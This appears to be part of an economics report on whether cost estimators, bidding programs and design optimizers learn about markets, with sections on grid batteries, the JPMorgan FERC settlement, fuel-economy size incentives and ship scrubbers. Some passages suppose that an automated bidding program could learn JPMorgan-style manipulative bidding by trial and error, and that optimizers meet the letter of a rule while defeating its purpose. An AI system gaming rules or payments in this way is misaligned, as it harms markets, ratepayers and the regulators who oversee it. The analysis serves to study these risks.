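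Without a price database, a language model can give very imprecise cost estimates. Oga's *A Demand-Side Benchmark for Consumer-Facing Construction Cost Questions* tested OpenAI's gpt-5.5 on 40 questions about Japanese home renovation. In the median answer, the largest figure was ten times the smallest. Repeating a question changed this ratio in 19 of 20 cases. The ratio overstates the imprecision because one figure can be a price per square meter and the other the total for a whole project. Oga did not test whether the answers were accurate, and has a commercial interest in a competing cost engine.

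A language model's estimate may be imprecise but still draw on causes that a boosted tree cannot represent. Buckmann and colleagues asked a reasoning model what share of mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, was seriously behind on payment in 2019. Its written reasoning addressed whether the county was still recovering from Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012. This did not make the model reliable, and its answers across many such questions were no more consistently accurate than those of a similar model without the reasoning step. But a cost estimator built on it could connect a storm with a price, which a boosted tree could not learn to do from drawings alone.

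### Tests for absorbed knowledge

Low error on new parts is weak evidence that a cost estimator has learned about the economy. Arıkan et al. and Yoo and Kang both tested their models on parts from the same collections as the training parts, so a model could do well by learning how geometry affects cost while treating market conditions as constant. Three other tests would more directly measure what an estimator has learned.

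A researcher can hold out one region, train the estimator on the others, and test it on the held-out region. In the invented example, a regression trained only on region A would underestimate the cost of every part from region B by $4. An error that is the same for every part indicates that the model has learned how shape affects cost but lacks information about local conditions. If the data cover many regions and include local wages, a model that predicts costs correctly in a new region would have learned how wages affect cost, rather than just memorizing a constant for each region. Researchers could hold out years or suppliers in the same way.

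**Probing.** Researchers could use probes, the simple regressions that Acero fitted to market networks, to look in a cost estimator for facts such as the region where a part was made. Buckmann and colleagues combined probing with the previous test by fitting probes on counties in some American states and checking them on counties in others. With about 50 known examples, the probes were often more accurate than the language model's written answers. Models fitted only to other statistics were usually less accurate than the written answers. Adding those answers as rough labels for the missing statistic almost always made the models more accurate than the answers themselves, without any known examples of that statistic. A cost estimator that outputs only a number gives no written answers about regions, so researchers would still need some known examples.

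Probing a cost estimator would also need a control. If one car maker's drawings share a style, a probe might identify the car maker from any network that processes drawings, even if the network learned nothing from prices. The researcher could train a second network on the same drawings to predict machining time. If a probe recovers a fact much better from the price-trained network, that fact probably came from the prices.

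In a **price shock** test, the researcher changes one economic condition and checks whether the predictions respond correctly. If an estimator has a column for the price of steel, raising it from $2 to $3 a kilogram should add $1 to a 1 kg part and $3 to a 3 kg part. An estimator that raises both estimates by the same percentage has learned only that steel prices and costs tend to move together. Arıkan and colleagues' trees have no such column, so a change in the steel price cannot change their predictions.

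The frozen quotes for chemical reactions would suit this test well. A researcher could multiply the listed price of one catalyst by ten and see whether an agent's estimate follows the list or stays near a price it learned in training. The researcher could also extend Wentworth's test to language models by keeping the quotes the same but mentioning a strike at the mine in one set of instructions and a permanent export tax in another. The cost of a batch bought today should be identical in both. If the agent's estimates for a five-year supply differ sensibly, it is using knowledge of the cause.

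A learned cost estimator gives a design optimizer a predicted cost for every shape, and may represent rough prices for materials and for features such as deep pockets. Someone could work out how costs vary over time by comparing successive versions of the estimator, and how they vary across places and companies if the training data recorded regions and suppliers. The optimizer has no information about why costs vary or about particular buyers, unless its estimator is a language model or was trained on customers' histories.

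## Grid batteries and optimizers large enough to move the price

Hayek's tin user and the bracket program buy too little to affect the prices they pay. A large grid battery, which stores power in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, often trades enough to move the price of power. Charging adds to demand, which raises the price the owner pays, and discharging adds to supply, which lowers the price the owner receives. A battery that does this is a price-maker, and its bidding program must account for how the rest of the market will react.

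### What a battery loses by treating prices as fixed

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a battery can hold 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) and loses none of the energy it stores. If it buys *q* MWh at night, the price is 30 + 0.1*q* dollars per MWh, and if it sells them in the evening, the price is 80 − 0.2*q*. Its profit is

*q*(80 − 0.2*q*) − *q*(30 + 0.1*q*) = 50*q* − 0.3*q*²

A program that treats the opening prices of $30 and $80 as fixed calculates a profit of $50 on every MWh, so it trades all 150 MWh for a predicted profit of $7,500. But its trades push the prices to $45 and $50, so it earns $750. A program that allows for this effect trades 83 MWh.

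| Program | Energy traded | Buying price | Selling price | Profit | Generation cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats opening prices as fixed | 150 MWh | $45.00 | $50.00 | $750 | $4,125 |
| Allows for its own effect | 83 MWh | $38.33 | $63.33 | $2,083 | $3,125 |

The last column assumes that the price at any moment equals the cost of the most expensive power in use. On that assumption, the program with less information about the market does more good, because it moves more power from cheap hours to expensive ones.

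Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, prove a limit on this loss. If prices change linearly with demand, a central planner could save at most 4/3 as much with a battery as a profit-maximizing owner does. The example reaches this limit if the battery is slightly larger. A planner would then trade 167 MWh, which brings both prices to $46.67, saves $4,167 and earns no profit from the trades. The limit doesn't hold for some curves that get steeper as demand rises, and real electricity prices tend to climb steeply when supplies run short.

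The battery's program has to vary the amount it trades to measure its own effect on prices. If it only updated its prices, then the day after its first trade it would have $45 and $50 on record, calculate that trading is still profitable, and repeat its mistake by trading 150 MWh again. If it traded 100 MWh one day instead, the prices would be $40 and $60, and comparing the two days would give both slopes. In a real market the weather also changes prices, so the program would need many more trials. A price-taker can't experiment on the market this way, because its trades don't move prices.

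### The cost of buying one more unit

The same reasoning applies to any large buyer. If the price *p* depends on the quantity *q*, the buyer's total outlay is *pq*, and one more unit adds

*p* + *q* × d*p*/d*q* = *p*(1 + 1/ε)

where ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer this buyer when the price rises by 1%. The buyer pays the price of the extra unit and also a little more for all the others. For the battery trading 83 MWh, ε is 4.6, so another MWh adds $46.67 to its outlay although the price is only $38.33. Selling that MWh would add exactly $46.67 to its revenue, which is why it stops there.

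If other buyers don't change their purchases, a buyer with a share *w* of the market has ε = *E*/*w*, where *E* is the elasticity of the whole market's supply. Buying one more unit then adds *p*(1 + *w*/*E*) to the buyer's total spending. If *E* is 0.5, a workshop that buys a millionth of the aluminium on sale effectively pays 0.0002% more than the price for its last kilogram, and can safely ignore the difference. A carmaker that buys a tenth of the aluminium effectively pays 20% more.

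A price-taker that minimizes today's cost can ignore whether a strike or a tariff raised aluminium to $4, but the cause matters to a large buyer, whose designs change the price. Under a tariff, foreign smelters can probably supply much more metal at close to $4, while during a strike there may be little more to buy. If ε is 20 under the tariff and 2 during the strike, the carmaker's last kilogram adds $4.20 to its outlay in the first case and $6.00 in the second, so the best design today differs even though the price is the same. The carmaker's program could still make the right choice without any concept of a strike if it had a good estimate of ε.

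### Training a program to bid

In *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a bidding program with both versions of the problem. A neural network forecasts prices for the next 24 hours from the previous day's prices and demand. An optimizer then plans when to charge and discharge, and also calculates the value of one more stored MWh. This value is a shadow price, like Kantorovich's multipliers, and it determines the bids. Suppose a stored MWh is worth $40, the battery loses 10% each way, and discharging causes $10 of wear per MWh. The program then offers to sell at $10 + $40/0.9 = $54.44 and to buy at $40 × 0.9 = $36.

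The last stage simulates how the market responds to the bids. Write *x* for the energy discharged, *y* for the energy charged, *S* and *D* for the selling and buying bids, and λ for the market price without the battery. Leaving out the steps into which real bids are divided, the simulated market chooses *x* and *y* to maximize

price-taker: λ(*x* − *y*) − (*Sx* − *Dy*)
price-maker: [λ − *f*(*x* − *y*)](*x* − *y*) − (*Sx* − *Dy*)

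The sensitivity function *f* gives the fall in price caused by the battery's net sales. It is zero when the battery does nothing and rises with the amount sold. Yi and colleagues introduce it because a battery's owner doesn't know the costs of all the other suppliers, so one curve has to represent those costs together.

Training compares the battery's schedule under the forecasts with the best schedule in hindsight and adjusts the forecasting network to reduce the difference. A battery earns money from price peaks and troughs, so a forecast with a low average error can still produce poor bids. Training may even make the forecasts less accurate overall while improving the bids.

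Yi and colleagues trained the program on New York electricity prices and demand from 2017 and 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. As a price-taker in New York City, it earned about 21% more than one earlier method and 5% more than another. When wear increased faster with use, it earned about 15% and 7% more. As a price-maker, it earned more than the one earlier method that could handle the task, but Yi and colleagues give no percentage.

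The price-maker test is weak evidence of whether a program can learn its own influence on prices, because the researchers chose the sensitivity function themselves. They tried 10(*x* − *y*) and 100(*x* − *y*)³. With power in megawatts, these lower the price by $5 and $12.50 per MWh when the battery discharges at its full half a megawatt, far more than such a small battery would move prices across a city. Past prices don't directly reveal the true curve, because they don't show what the price would have been if the battery had traded differently. Yi and colleagues leave the problem of inferring it to future work.

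### How strategic batteries distort a market

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues (2024), in *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets*, compare profit-maximizing batteries with batteries that a central operator runs to minimize generation cost. Their model has two markets, as most American grids do. One settles on the day before delivery, and the other corrects for differences between forecast and actual demand. Some power plants are too slow to take part in the second. A single profit-maximizing battery distorts the result in three ways:

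1. It sells less energy in total.
2. It moves some of its trading from the day-ahead market to the real-time market.
3. It responds too weakly to unexpected changes in demand.

A battery that does all this still achieves between 75% and 89% of the reduction in generation costs that the central operator would. With 2024 prices and demand, the figure is 85% for California and 79% for Texas. Five competing batteries achieve 99% in California and 98% in Texas.

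Rules aimed at one distortion can make another worse. When Anunrojwong and colleagues required each battery's average real-time sales to be zero, the batteries held back more energy and generation costs rose. Subsidizing sales never reduced generation costs by more than the subsidy. Competition reduced all three distortions.

California had about 15 gigawatts of batteries in March 2026, and its demand on a typical day is 20 to 40 gigawatts. Many owners share that capacity, but full power lines can isolate part of a grid and leave one battery with few local competitors. Anunrojwong and colleagues also describe an Australian battery that stored 150 MWh, as much as the one in the example. In March 2023, its bids rose from the lowest permitted price to $10,000 per MWh after a generator failed, and to $15,000 after a forecast changed. It set the market price, and the Australian regulator concluded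 that batteries may have market power at certain times.

Market power is harder to detect in a battery than in a gas plant. A regulator can compare a gas plant's bid with the price of gas, but a battery's bid depends on what its owner expects to earn later. Battery owners also hold back energy out of caution. Qi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Uncertainty Disclosure for Facilitating Enhanced Energy Storage Dispatch*, point out that owners get little information about how uncertain conditions are across the grid. In a simulation based on New England, giving owners more of this information raised their profits by an average of 13%. A high bid alone therefore doesn't show whether an owner is using market power or working from a vague forecast.

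### Rivals and their expectations

Once another large battery enters the market, an owner has to account for its trades as well as the slope. If two owners have batteries like the one in the example, and each knows both slopes but assumes the other battery is idle, each trades 83 MWh. Together they trade 167 MWh, which eliminates the difference between the two prices, so both earn nothing.

Each owner's best trade is 83.3 MWh minus half the other's trade. If each owner responds to the other's previous trade, both trades go from 83.3 MWh to 41.7, 62.5, and then 52.1, and eventually settle at 55.6 MWh. Each owner then earns $926.

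*Bidding strategies for energy storage operators in a 100% renewable electricity market* (Abate, Keles and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure to study part of Denmark's grid in 2030, assuming all its power comes from wind and sun. Every battery starts idle. Each owner then calculates the most profitable schedule given the others' latest schedules, and the process repeats until no schedule changes. A single owner holds back capacity, but with only three owners, strategic behavior reduces total welfare by less than 1%.

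With two owners, the outcome depended on the calculation's starting schedules, and on a summer day several outcomes were stable. An owner in that position could know everything about demand, weather and both batteries and still be unable to work out what the rival will do. Knowing what the rival expects would help. A bidding program that represented those expectations would contain a human model, though a limited one, since the rival in these calculations only maximizes profit.

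Modeling rivals is most useful in a market with a few large sellers, so the need for it doesn't grow steadily with the size of the market. Abate and colleagues find that a single owner's bids have little effect once there is enough competition, so each owner is nearly a price-taker again.

### The market's rules and the JPMorgan settlement

Large traders can also gain from knowing how a market calculates payments. *Storage-Based Strategic Manipulation of Constraint-Binding Patterns in Power Networks* (Davoudi, Mou and Qin, 2026) studies a battery owner who also holds financial transmission rights, which are contracts whose value depends on price differences between places. Some of these contracts strengthen the owner's incentive to influence which power lines are full. The battery can then leave society worse off than if it didn't exist.

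The best-known case involved power plants, and people devised the bids. In July 2013, an energy trading unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $410 million to settle an investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets. The total was a $285 million penalty plus $125 million in forfeited profits. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a team in Houston developed the bids and submitted them in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. The unit admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

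The bids were meant to collect make-whole payments, which grid operators make when market revenue doesn't cover the bid of a plant they have called on. For example, if a plant bids $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator adds $20. The payments protect plants that bid in good faith. Many of JPMorgan's plants were old and inefficient and usually cost more to run than the market paid. FERC's investigators found that JPMorgan's unit submitted bids that appeared economical in the operators' software but were meant to bring in payments far above market prices.

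Estimating how bids move the market price would not have revealed this opportunity, because the bids were expected to lose money at market prices. The unit had to know about payments outside the market. FERC's investigators also found that the unit received daily reports on which plants the operators had called on and at what price, and that it learned to predict what the software would award by testing its strategies. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) reports that the state's grid operator first noticed the bidding in January 2011 and tightened its rules, but that JPMorgan kept testing them.

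A program that controlled bids and received the same daily reports could in principle learn the same relationship by trial and error. It would need to represent only which bids lead to which payments, not what the payments are for. Giving it the full rulebook might not prevent this, because FERC's ban on manipulation depends partly on intent and also covers conduct that breaks no specific market rule. To recognize what the ban covers, the program would have to know why the payments exist and what regulators count as deception, which is far more institutional knowledge than it needs to estimate a slope.

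### Small users of the same program

A design tool can reach this scale even if each of its users is small. Suppose thousands of workshops run the bracket program and the aluminium bracket needs a special alloy. If the alloy costs $3.20 a kilogram and other prices are as before, the aluminium bracket is 28 cents cheaper than the steel one, so every copy of the program chooses it. If the workshops add 10% to demand for the alloy and *E* is 0.5, its price rises by about 20%, to $3.84. The aluminium bracket then costs 10 cents more than the steel one, and every copy switches to steel. The alloy's price falls back to $3.20, and the cycle can repeat.

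Each copy of the software chooses correctly for the price it receives, but the copies' combined choices change that price. If the workshops updated their designs at different times, the alloy's price would settle at about $3.67, with 73% of the workshops using it and none saving any money. No workshop could tell from the price that other copies of its own software had changed it.

The software's developer might be able to tell, because it could collect all the users' choices. It could also limit the group's purchases, as the battery does. If it recommended the alloy to only 36% of users, the price would be about $3.43, and each of those users would save 14 cents a bracket. The developer would then be coordinating buyers to hold down a supplier's price, which might raise concerns under competition law. It would also need to estimate how the alloy's producers and its own customers would respond,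 so the developer or a shared server would hold the economic knowledge even if each workshop's copy of the software had none.

No published study appears to have measured a shift in demand caused by shared design software. Such a shift is most plausible for specialized materials with few producers, and much less plausible for ordinary steel.

### Memory chips and electricity for AI

AI data centers provide good recent evidence that buyers with similar plans can together move a price. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to roughly 4.5 times its earlier level. If this were entirely due to demand, *E* would be about 0.03, and a buyer with a tenth of the market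 would effectively pay more than four times the price for its last chip. This is only a rough illustration, because manufacturers' willingness to supply also changed.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Other buyers pay the higher prices too, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes consumer electronics makers struggling to absorb them.

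The price doesn't reflect the whole shortage, however. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that price increases slowed sharply in the fourth quarter while the shortage got worse, because manufacturers were restricting shipments. AI and cloud companies have been signing three- to five-year supply agreements that cover up to 70% of manufacturers' capacity (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). A phone designer's program given only the price could choose a chip that no supplier will deliver.

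Electricity shows a similar pattern, although its causes are more disputed. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, links a jump in the auction price to the growth of data centers. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, even with a temporary cap. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's charges and nearly half of the $63.6 billion charged over four auctions. Supply has barely responded, with only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity succeeding in the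 latest auction, according to Power Magazine.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. They estimate that errors in its model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and also criticize the auction's design. Both explanations could be right, since a badly designed auction can make the same increase in demand more expensive.

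PJM buys capacity in these auctions to meet a forecast that includes demand that doesn't exist yet, so buyers can raise the price just by being expected to build. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast.

These cases show that supply can be rigid enough for combined demand to move prices a lot. They are weaker evidence about shared software, because a few very large companies do much of the buying and each plans separately.

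A large battery's bidding program has price forecasts, a value for its stored energy and an estimate of how far its own trades move the price. Someone with a long record of those trades and the resulting prices could work out how steeply other suppliers' costs rise. With rivals' bids as well, they might predict how those rivals will respond. The program has no explanation of why rivals behave as they do, and even if it learns which bids earn the most, it has no information about what the market's payments are for.

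## Vehicle size rules, ship exhaust and cost minimization around regulation

JPMorgan's energy traders had to learn how a market calculated payments before they could exploit it, but an optimizer can get around a rule without information about the rule's purpose. It needs only the rule's formula and a way to satisfy it more cheaply than regulators expected. Economists use the term regulatory arbitrage for meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

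American fuel economy targets and an international limit on ships' sulfur emissions have let companies save money by choosing designs that harm other people. A program minimizing the same costs under the same rules would choose the same designs.

### Why unpriced harms grow

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the price does not include. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the workshop that makes pump brackets produces 20 liters of dirty coolant a day, which it can either treat or pour into a river for free. If it pours away *x* liters, treating the rest costs *C*(*x*) = ½(20 − *x*)² dollars. A program that minimizes the workshop's own cost stops where pouring away a little more would save nothing:

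*C*′(*x*) = −(20 − *x*) = 0

This gives *x* = 20, so all the coolant goes into the river. Now suppose each liter does $8 of damage downstream, and the program minimizes the workshop's cost plus this harm, *H*(*x*) = 8*x*. The condition becomes

*C*′(*x*) + *H*′(*x*) = −(20 − *x*) + 8 = 0

and *x* falls to 12. Treating the other eight liters costs $32 a day and prevents $64 of damage.

The first liter treated costs 50 cents and prevents $8 of damage. Such bargains are common because a small change to a design that already minimizes private cost usually adds very little to that cost. An optimizer rejects them if the benefit goes to someone else, and it will choose a design that does any amount of unpriced harm if that saves a cent. Adding the $8 of damage to the cost function corrects this, even though the program has no information about rivers.

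### Fuel economy targets that loosen with size

After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, the US government began setting fuel economy standards for new vehicles. The early standards did not depend on a car's size, and carmakers met them partly by building smaller, lighter cars, which protected their occupants less well in crashes. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the agency responded by tying each vehicle's target to its footprint, which is the wheelbase multiplied by the track width, or roughly the area of the rectangle between the four tires. Since model year 2011, larger vehicles have had lower miles-per-gallon (mpg) targets.

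A carmaker can therefore comply by making a car more efficient or by making it bigger. Suppose a design is 1 mpg short of its target. If improving its efficiency by 1 mpg costs $300 and enlarging it enough to lower the target by 1 mpg costs $100, a cost minimizer enlarges the car.

Each further improvement usually costs more than the last. Suppose a car is 4 mpg short of its target, raising its fuel economy by *a* mpg costs 150*a*² dollars, and lowering its target by *b* mpg costs 50*b*² dollars. The total cost of closing the gap is lowest when the next small reduction costs the same either way, so 300*a* = 100*b*.

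| Method | Fuel economy gained | Target lowered by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 4 mpg | 0 mpg | $2,400 |
| Size only | 0 mpg | 4 mpg | $800 |
| Cheapest combination | 1 mpg | 3 mpg | $600 |

The rule was meant to save fuel, but three quarters of the compliance comes from making the car bigger.

These figures leave out the extra fuel that a larger car burns. In the simpler example with fixed costs, suppose enlarging the car enough to lower its target by 1 mpg also reduces its actual fuel economy by 0.4 mpg. The $100 then brings the car only 0.6 mpg closer to compliance, which works out to about $167 per mpg, still less than $300. Enlarging the car stops being cheaper only if the loss reaches two thirds of an mpg. If enlarging the car reduced its actual fuel economy by at least as much as its target, the car would get no closer to compliance.

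The same reasoning applies to any target curve. Write *e* for fuel economy, *s* for footprint, *T*(*s*) for the target, and *C*(*e*, *s*) for the cost of the car minus what buyers will pay for it. A program that minimizes *C* while keeping *e* at or above *T*(*s*) stops where

∂*C*/∂*e* = λ
∂*C*/∂*s* = −λ*T*′(*s*)

Here λ is the rule's shadow price, the amount the carmaker would save if the target were 1 mpg lower. *T*′(*s*) is negative because the target falls as the car grows, so the program keeps adding size beyond what buyers will pay for. This incentive disappears if the target is the same for every size or if λ is zero, which happens when missing the target costs nothing.

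### Predicted and observed growth

In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) estimated how strong the incentive to make vehicles larger would be. They combined an engineering model of vehicle design with a model of competition among a few large carmakers. Each simulated company could change its vehicles' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or trade acceleration for fuel economy. According to Science & Enterprise, the companies could also change prices, and the study covered 473 vehicles in 21 scenarios with different assumptions about what buyers want.

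The average size of vehicles sold rose by 2–32% in 20 of the 21 scenarios, which reduced the gains in fuel economy by 1–4 mpg and raised carbon dioxide emissions by 5–15%. The exception was a scenario in which buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration. The incentive to increase size was stronger for light trucks than for cars, and Whitefoot and Skerlos warn that this could make traffic more dangerous.

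The wide range shows how much the result depends on buyers' tastes, and a simulation cannot show what real carmakers did. Japan provides better evidence because its fuel economy targets fell in steps as cars got heavier. If the target drops at 1,000 kg, a carmaker with a 990 kg design can get an easier target by adding 10 kg. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars bunched at such thresholds and found that the rule had increased vehicle weight. Buyers' tastes alone would be unlikely to produce clusters at exactly those weights. In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee point out that extra weight also makes cars more dangerous to others in accidents, so avoiding one externality can make another worse.

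The American curve is smooth, so it has no steps for cars to cluster at. EPIC's *Fuel Standards Are Supersizing Our Vehicles* argues that the incentive is the same. That incentive is harder to detect, though. General Motors made the 2017 Buick LaCrosse 1.2 inches wider than the previous model and lengthened its wheelbase by 2.7 inches. Green Car Reports cites a calculation that this lowered the car's target by 1.4 mpg, but the new dimensions don't show whether the company wanted the easier target or a roomier car.

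The average footprint of new vehicles sold in the United States grew by 5.4% between model years 2008 and 2024, from 48.9 to 51.5 square feet, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Automotive Trends Report* (EPA, 2026). Some of this growth came from a shift toward larger types of vehicle, but the average footprint also grew by between 3.3% and 5.2% within each type. The growth is consistent with the low end of Whitefoot and Skerlos's range and far below the high end, although nobody can observe how large vehicles would have become without the rule.

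Buyers probably influenced vehicle size more than the rule did. Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production of Larger Vehicles?* estimates that enlarging a vehicle from 45 to 55 square feet would have earned about $2,700 in compliance credits under the 2022 rules if its fuel economy stayed the same. Buyers would have paid about $12,000 more for the larger vehicle. An enlargement costing less than $12,000 would therefore be worth making without the credits, so on these figures the credits change a carmaker's decision only if the enlargement costs between $12,000 and $14,700.

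### Cars that qualify as trucks

Under American rules, an automaker can also get a lower target by making a vehicle that counts as a light truck instead of a car. An SUV that weighs less than 6,000 pounds fully loaded can count as a truck if it has four-wheel drive and meets requirements such as minimum ground clearance, while a nearly identical two-wheel-drive version counts as a car. *Resources* estimates that changing a car to a truck is worth about $3,100 in credits, again assuming unchanged fuel economy. Buyers would pay about $8,900 extra for all-wheel drive.

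EPA reports that trucks reached a record 66% of new vehicles in model year 2024. Among lighter SUVs, 77% qualified as trucks, the highest share since at least 2000. NHTSA says that most vehicles in the truck class cannot realistically drive off road and are little use for moving cargo. It describes them as passenger vehicles with features added "solely to meet regulatory definitions". It also blames the separate standards for cars and trucks for the near disappearance of the station wagon. NHTSA wrote this while arguing for looser standards, and buyers' willingness to pay for all-wheel drive suggests that "solely" is too strong. But the agency is describing loopholes in its own rules, and the credits did reward carmakers for using them.

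### The standards in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, NHTSA proposed keeping footprint-based targets but fitting new curves to recent data. It also proposed moving many crossovers out of the truck class from model year 2028. In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had also been looser for larger vehicles. In September, NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), reset the fuel economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031 and changed how the agency classifies vehicles. NHTSA expects new vehicles to average 34.9 mpg in 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4 mpg, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

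The new standards carry no penalties, and environmental groups are preparing to challenge them in court, according to Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions*. If a carmaker can miss its target without paying a fine, λ is zero and the rule no longer affects design. An optimizer that counts only money then has no reason to enlarge a car to comply, which ends the arbitrage, but it also has no reason to improve the car's efficiency beyond what buyers will pay for.

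### Ships that wash their exhaust

Since January 2020, the International Maritime Organization has limited the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5%, down from 3.5%. The Baltic Sea has had a stricter limit of 0.1% since 2015. Shipowners can comply by buying cleaner fuel, or they can keep burning heavy fuel oil and fit a scrubber, which washes sulfur out of the exhaust. Many scrubbers discharge the dirty wash water into the sea. Euronews (2024) reports an estimate that ships release more than 200 million cubic meters of it into the Baltic each year.

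*Strong economic incentives of ship scrubbers promoting pollution* (Lunde Hermansson, Hassellöv and colleagues, 2024) compares what shipowners save by using scrubbers with the damage scrubbers do to the sea. Most of the ships had already recovered the cost of their scrubbers, and the industry was making billions of euros by burning cheap heavy oil, according to Offshore Energy's *Discharge of scrubber water into the Baltic Sea causes multi-million euro damage*. The researchers estimated the damage to the Baltic at more than €680 million between 2014 and 2022.

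These figures don't show whether scrubbers do more harm than good overall. The damage estimate covers only one sea, though ships use scrubbers in many, and it depends on how the researchers valued harm to marine life, which has no market price. The evidence about incentives is stronger. Shipowners kept the savings and paid nothing for the damage, so a program choosing between a scrubber and cleaner fuel would have left the damage out.

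Scrubbers are a less clear case of regulatory arbitrage than oversized cars. The sulfur limit was meant to clean the air, and the rules expressly allow scrubbers for that purpose. But the limit covers only one route by which sulfur and other pollutants leave a ship. An optimizer required to reduce air pollution will move the pollution into the water if that is cheaper.

By 2024, Germany, France, Portugal, Turkey and China had banned or restricted the discharge of scrubber water, and the Swedish port of Gothenburg had banned it, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Millions in costs due to discharge of scrubber water*. ECO Magazine's *Millions in Costs Due to Discharge of Scrubber Water* reports that Denmark had decided to ban discharge within 12 nautical miles of its coast.

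### Exploiting a rule and finding a new opening

An optimizer can exploit the footprint rule with very little knowledge. Engineers enter a formula that gives a target for every combination of wheelbase and track width, and the program treats it like any other limit, such as the strength of an axle. The program would choose the same car whether Congress wanted to reduce oil imports, clean the air or help a domestic manufacturer, so Wentworth's test would find no knowledge of the rule's purpose in the optimizer.

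A design optimizer can only find loopholes in the parts of the law that people have given it. If its engineers enter the target curve for cars but leave out the definition of a truck, it will enlarge the car but never turn it into a truck. If they also enter the definition, as conditions on four-wheel drive, weight and ground clearance, it can find a design that qualifies as a truck just as easily. In both cases, a person has already read the regulation and worked out which of its terms correspond to measurements the program can change.

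Finding openings directly in legal texts would take far more knowledge. A system would have to recognize that "off-highway" depends partly on the angle of a bumper, notice that two definitions treat similar vehicles differently, and judge how an agency or court would interpret an untried design. A language model might do some of this, since its training text covers laws and the disputes over them. That knowledge would make it more useful for compliance work, but it is knowledge of institutions, which a domain-restricted system is supposed to lack.

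Even with the current formula, an optimizer scored on a vehicle's profit over its whole production run would benefit from any clue about how regulators might change the rules. EPA says that manufacturers typically redesign a vehicle about every five years. A carmaker that planned for a fleet average of 50.4 mpg in 2031 may have paid for technology that the new standards don't require, and one that designed a crossover to count as a truck may find that it counts as a car from 2028. Predicting regulation well would require modeling elections, agencies and industry lobbying, which is much harder than calculating a vehicle's footprint.

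### Pricing the harm

The standard economic remedy is to add a price for the harm to the cost function, as in the coolant example. This leaves the program free to find the cheapest way to reduce the harm, including ways that regulators haven't thought of.

But someone has to choose the price, and they can set it to zero. In the computer model that supported its 2025 proposal, NHTSA assigned zero value to changes in "non-criteria emissions", a category that includes carbon dioxide. An optimizer with the same setting would treat carbon dioxide emissions as harmless, and its calculations would not reveal the omission.

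Pricing one harm can increase another. Charging ships for the sulfur they emit into the air but not for the wash water they discharge makes scrubbers more attractive, so both need a price. Some costing software can estimate a part's carbon emissions, which would give an optimizer a quantity to price, but many harms have no such estimate.

The timing of a discharge fee also matters, because a fee high enough to deter an owner from buying a scrubber may be too low to stop the owner from using one already installed. Suppose (with invented figures) that a scrubber costs $3 million, lasts ten years and saves $1.5 million a year in fuel costs, and that the ship discharges 2 million cubic meters of wash water a year. Ignoring interest, the scrubber saves $1.2 million a year after its own cost, so a fee of more than 60 cents per cubic meter would stop the owner from fitting one. Once the owner has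 paid for it, only a fee above 75 cents would make cleaner fuel cheaper. This is one way to understand Lunde Hermansson's warning, in *Holistic assessment of ship scrubbers, with emphasis on the marine environment*, that scrubbers may lock shipping into using heavy fuel oil.

### Constraints and human review

A developer can instead forbid certain solutions with a hard constraint, which the optimizer can't violate by accepting a penalty. This is useful when people can't agree on a price for a harm or when any amount of it is unacceptable. But a constraint blocks only the solutions its author thought of. An optimizer that may not enlarge a car could still turn it into a truck, and a ship that may not discharge near the coast can burn cleaner fuel there and switch back to heavy oil farther out.

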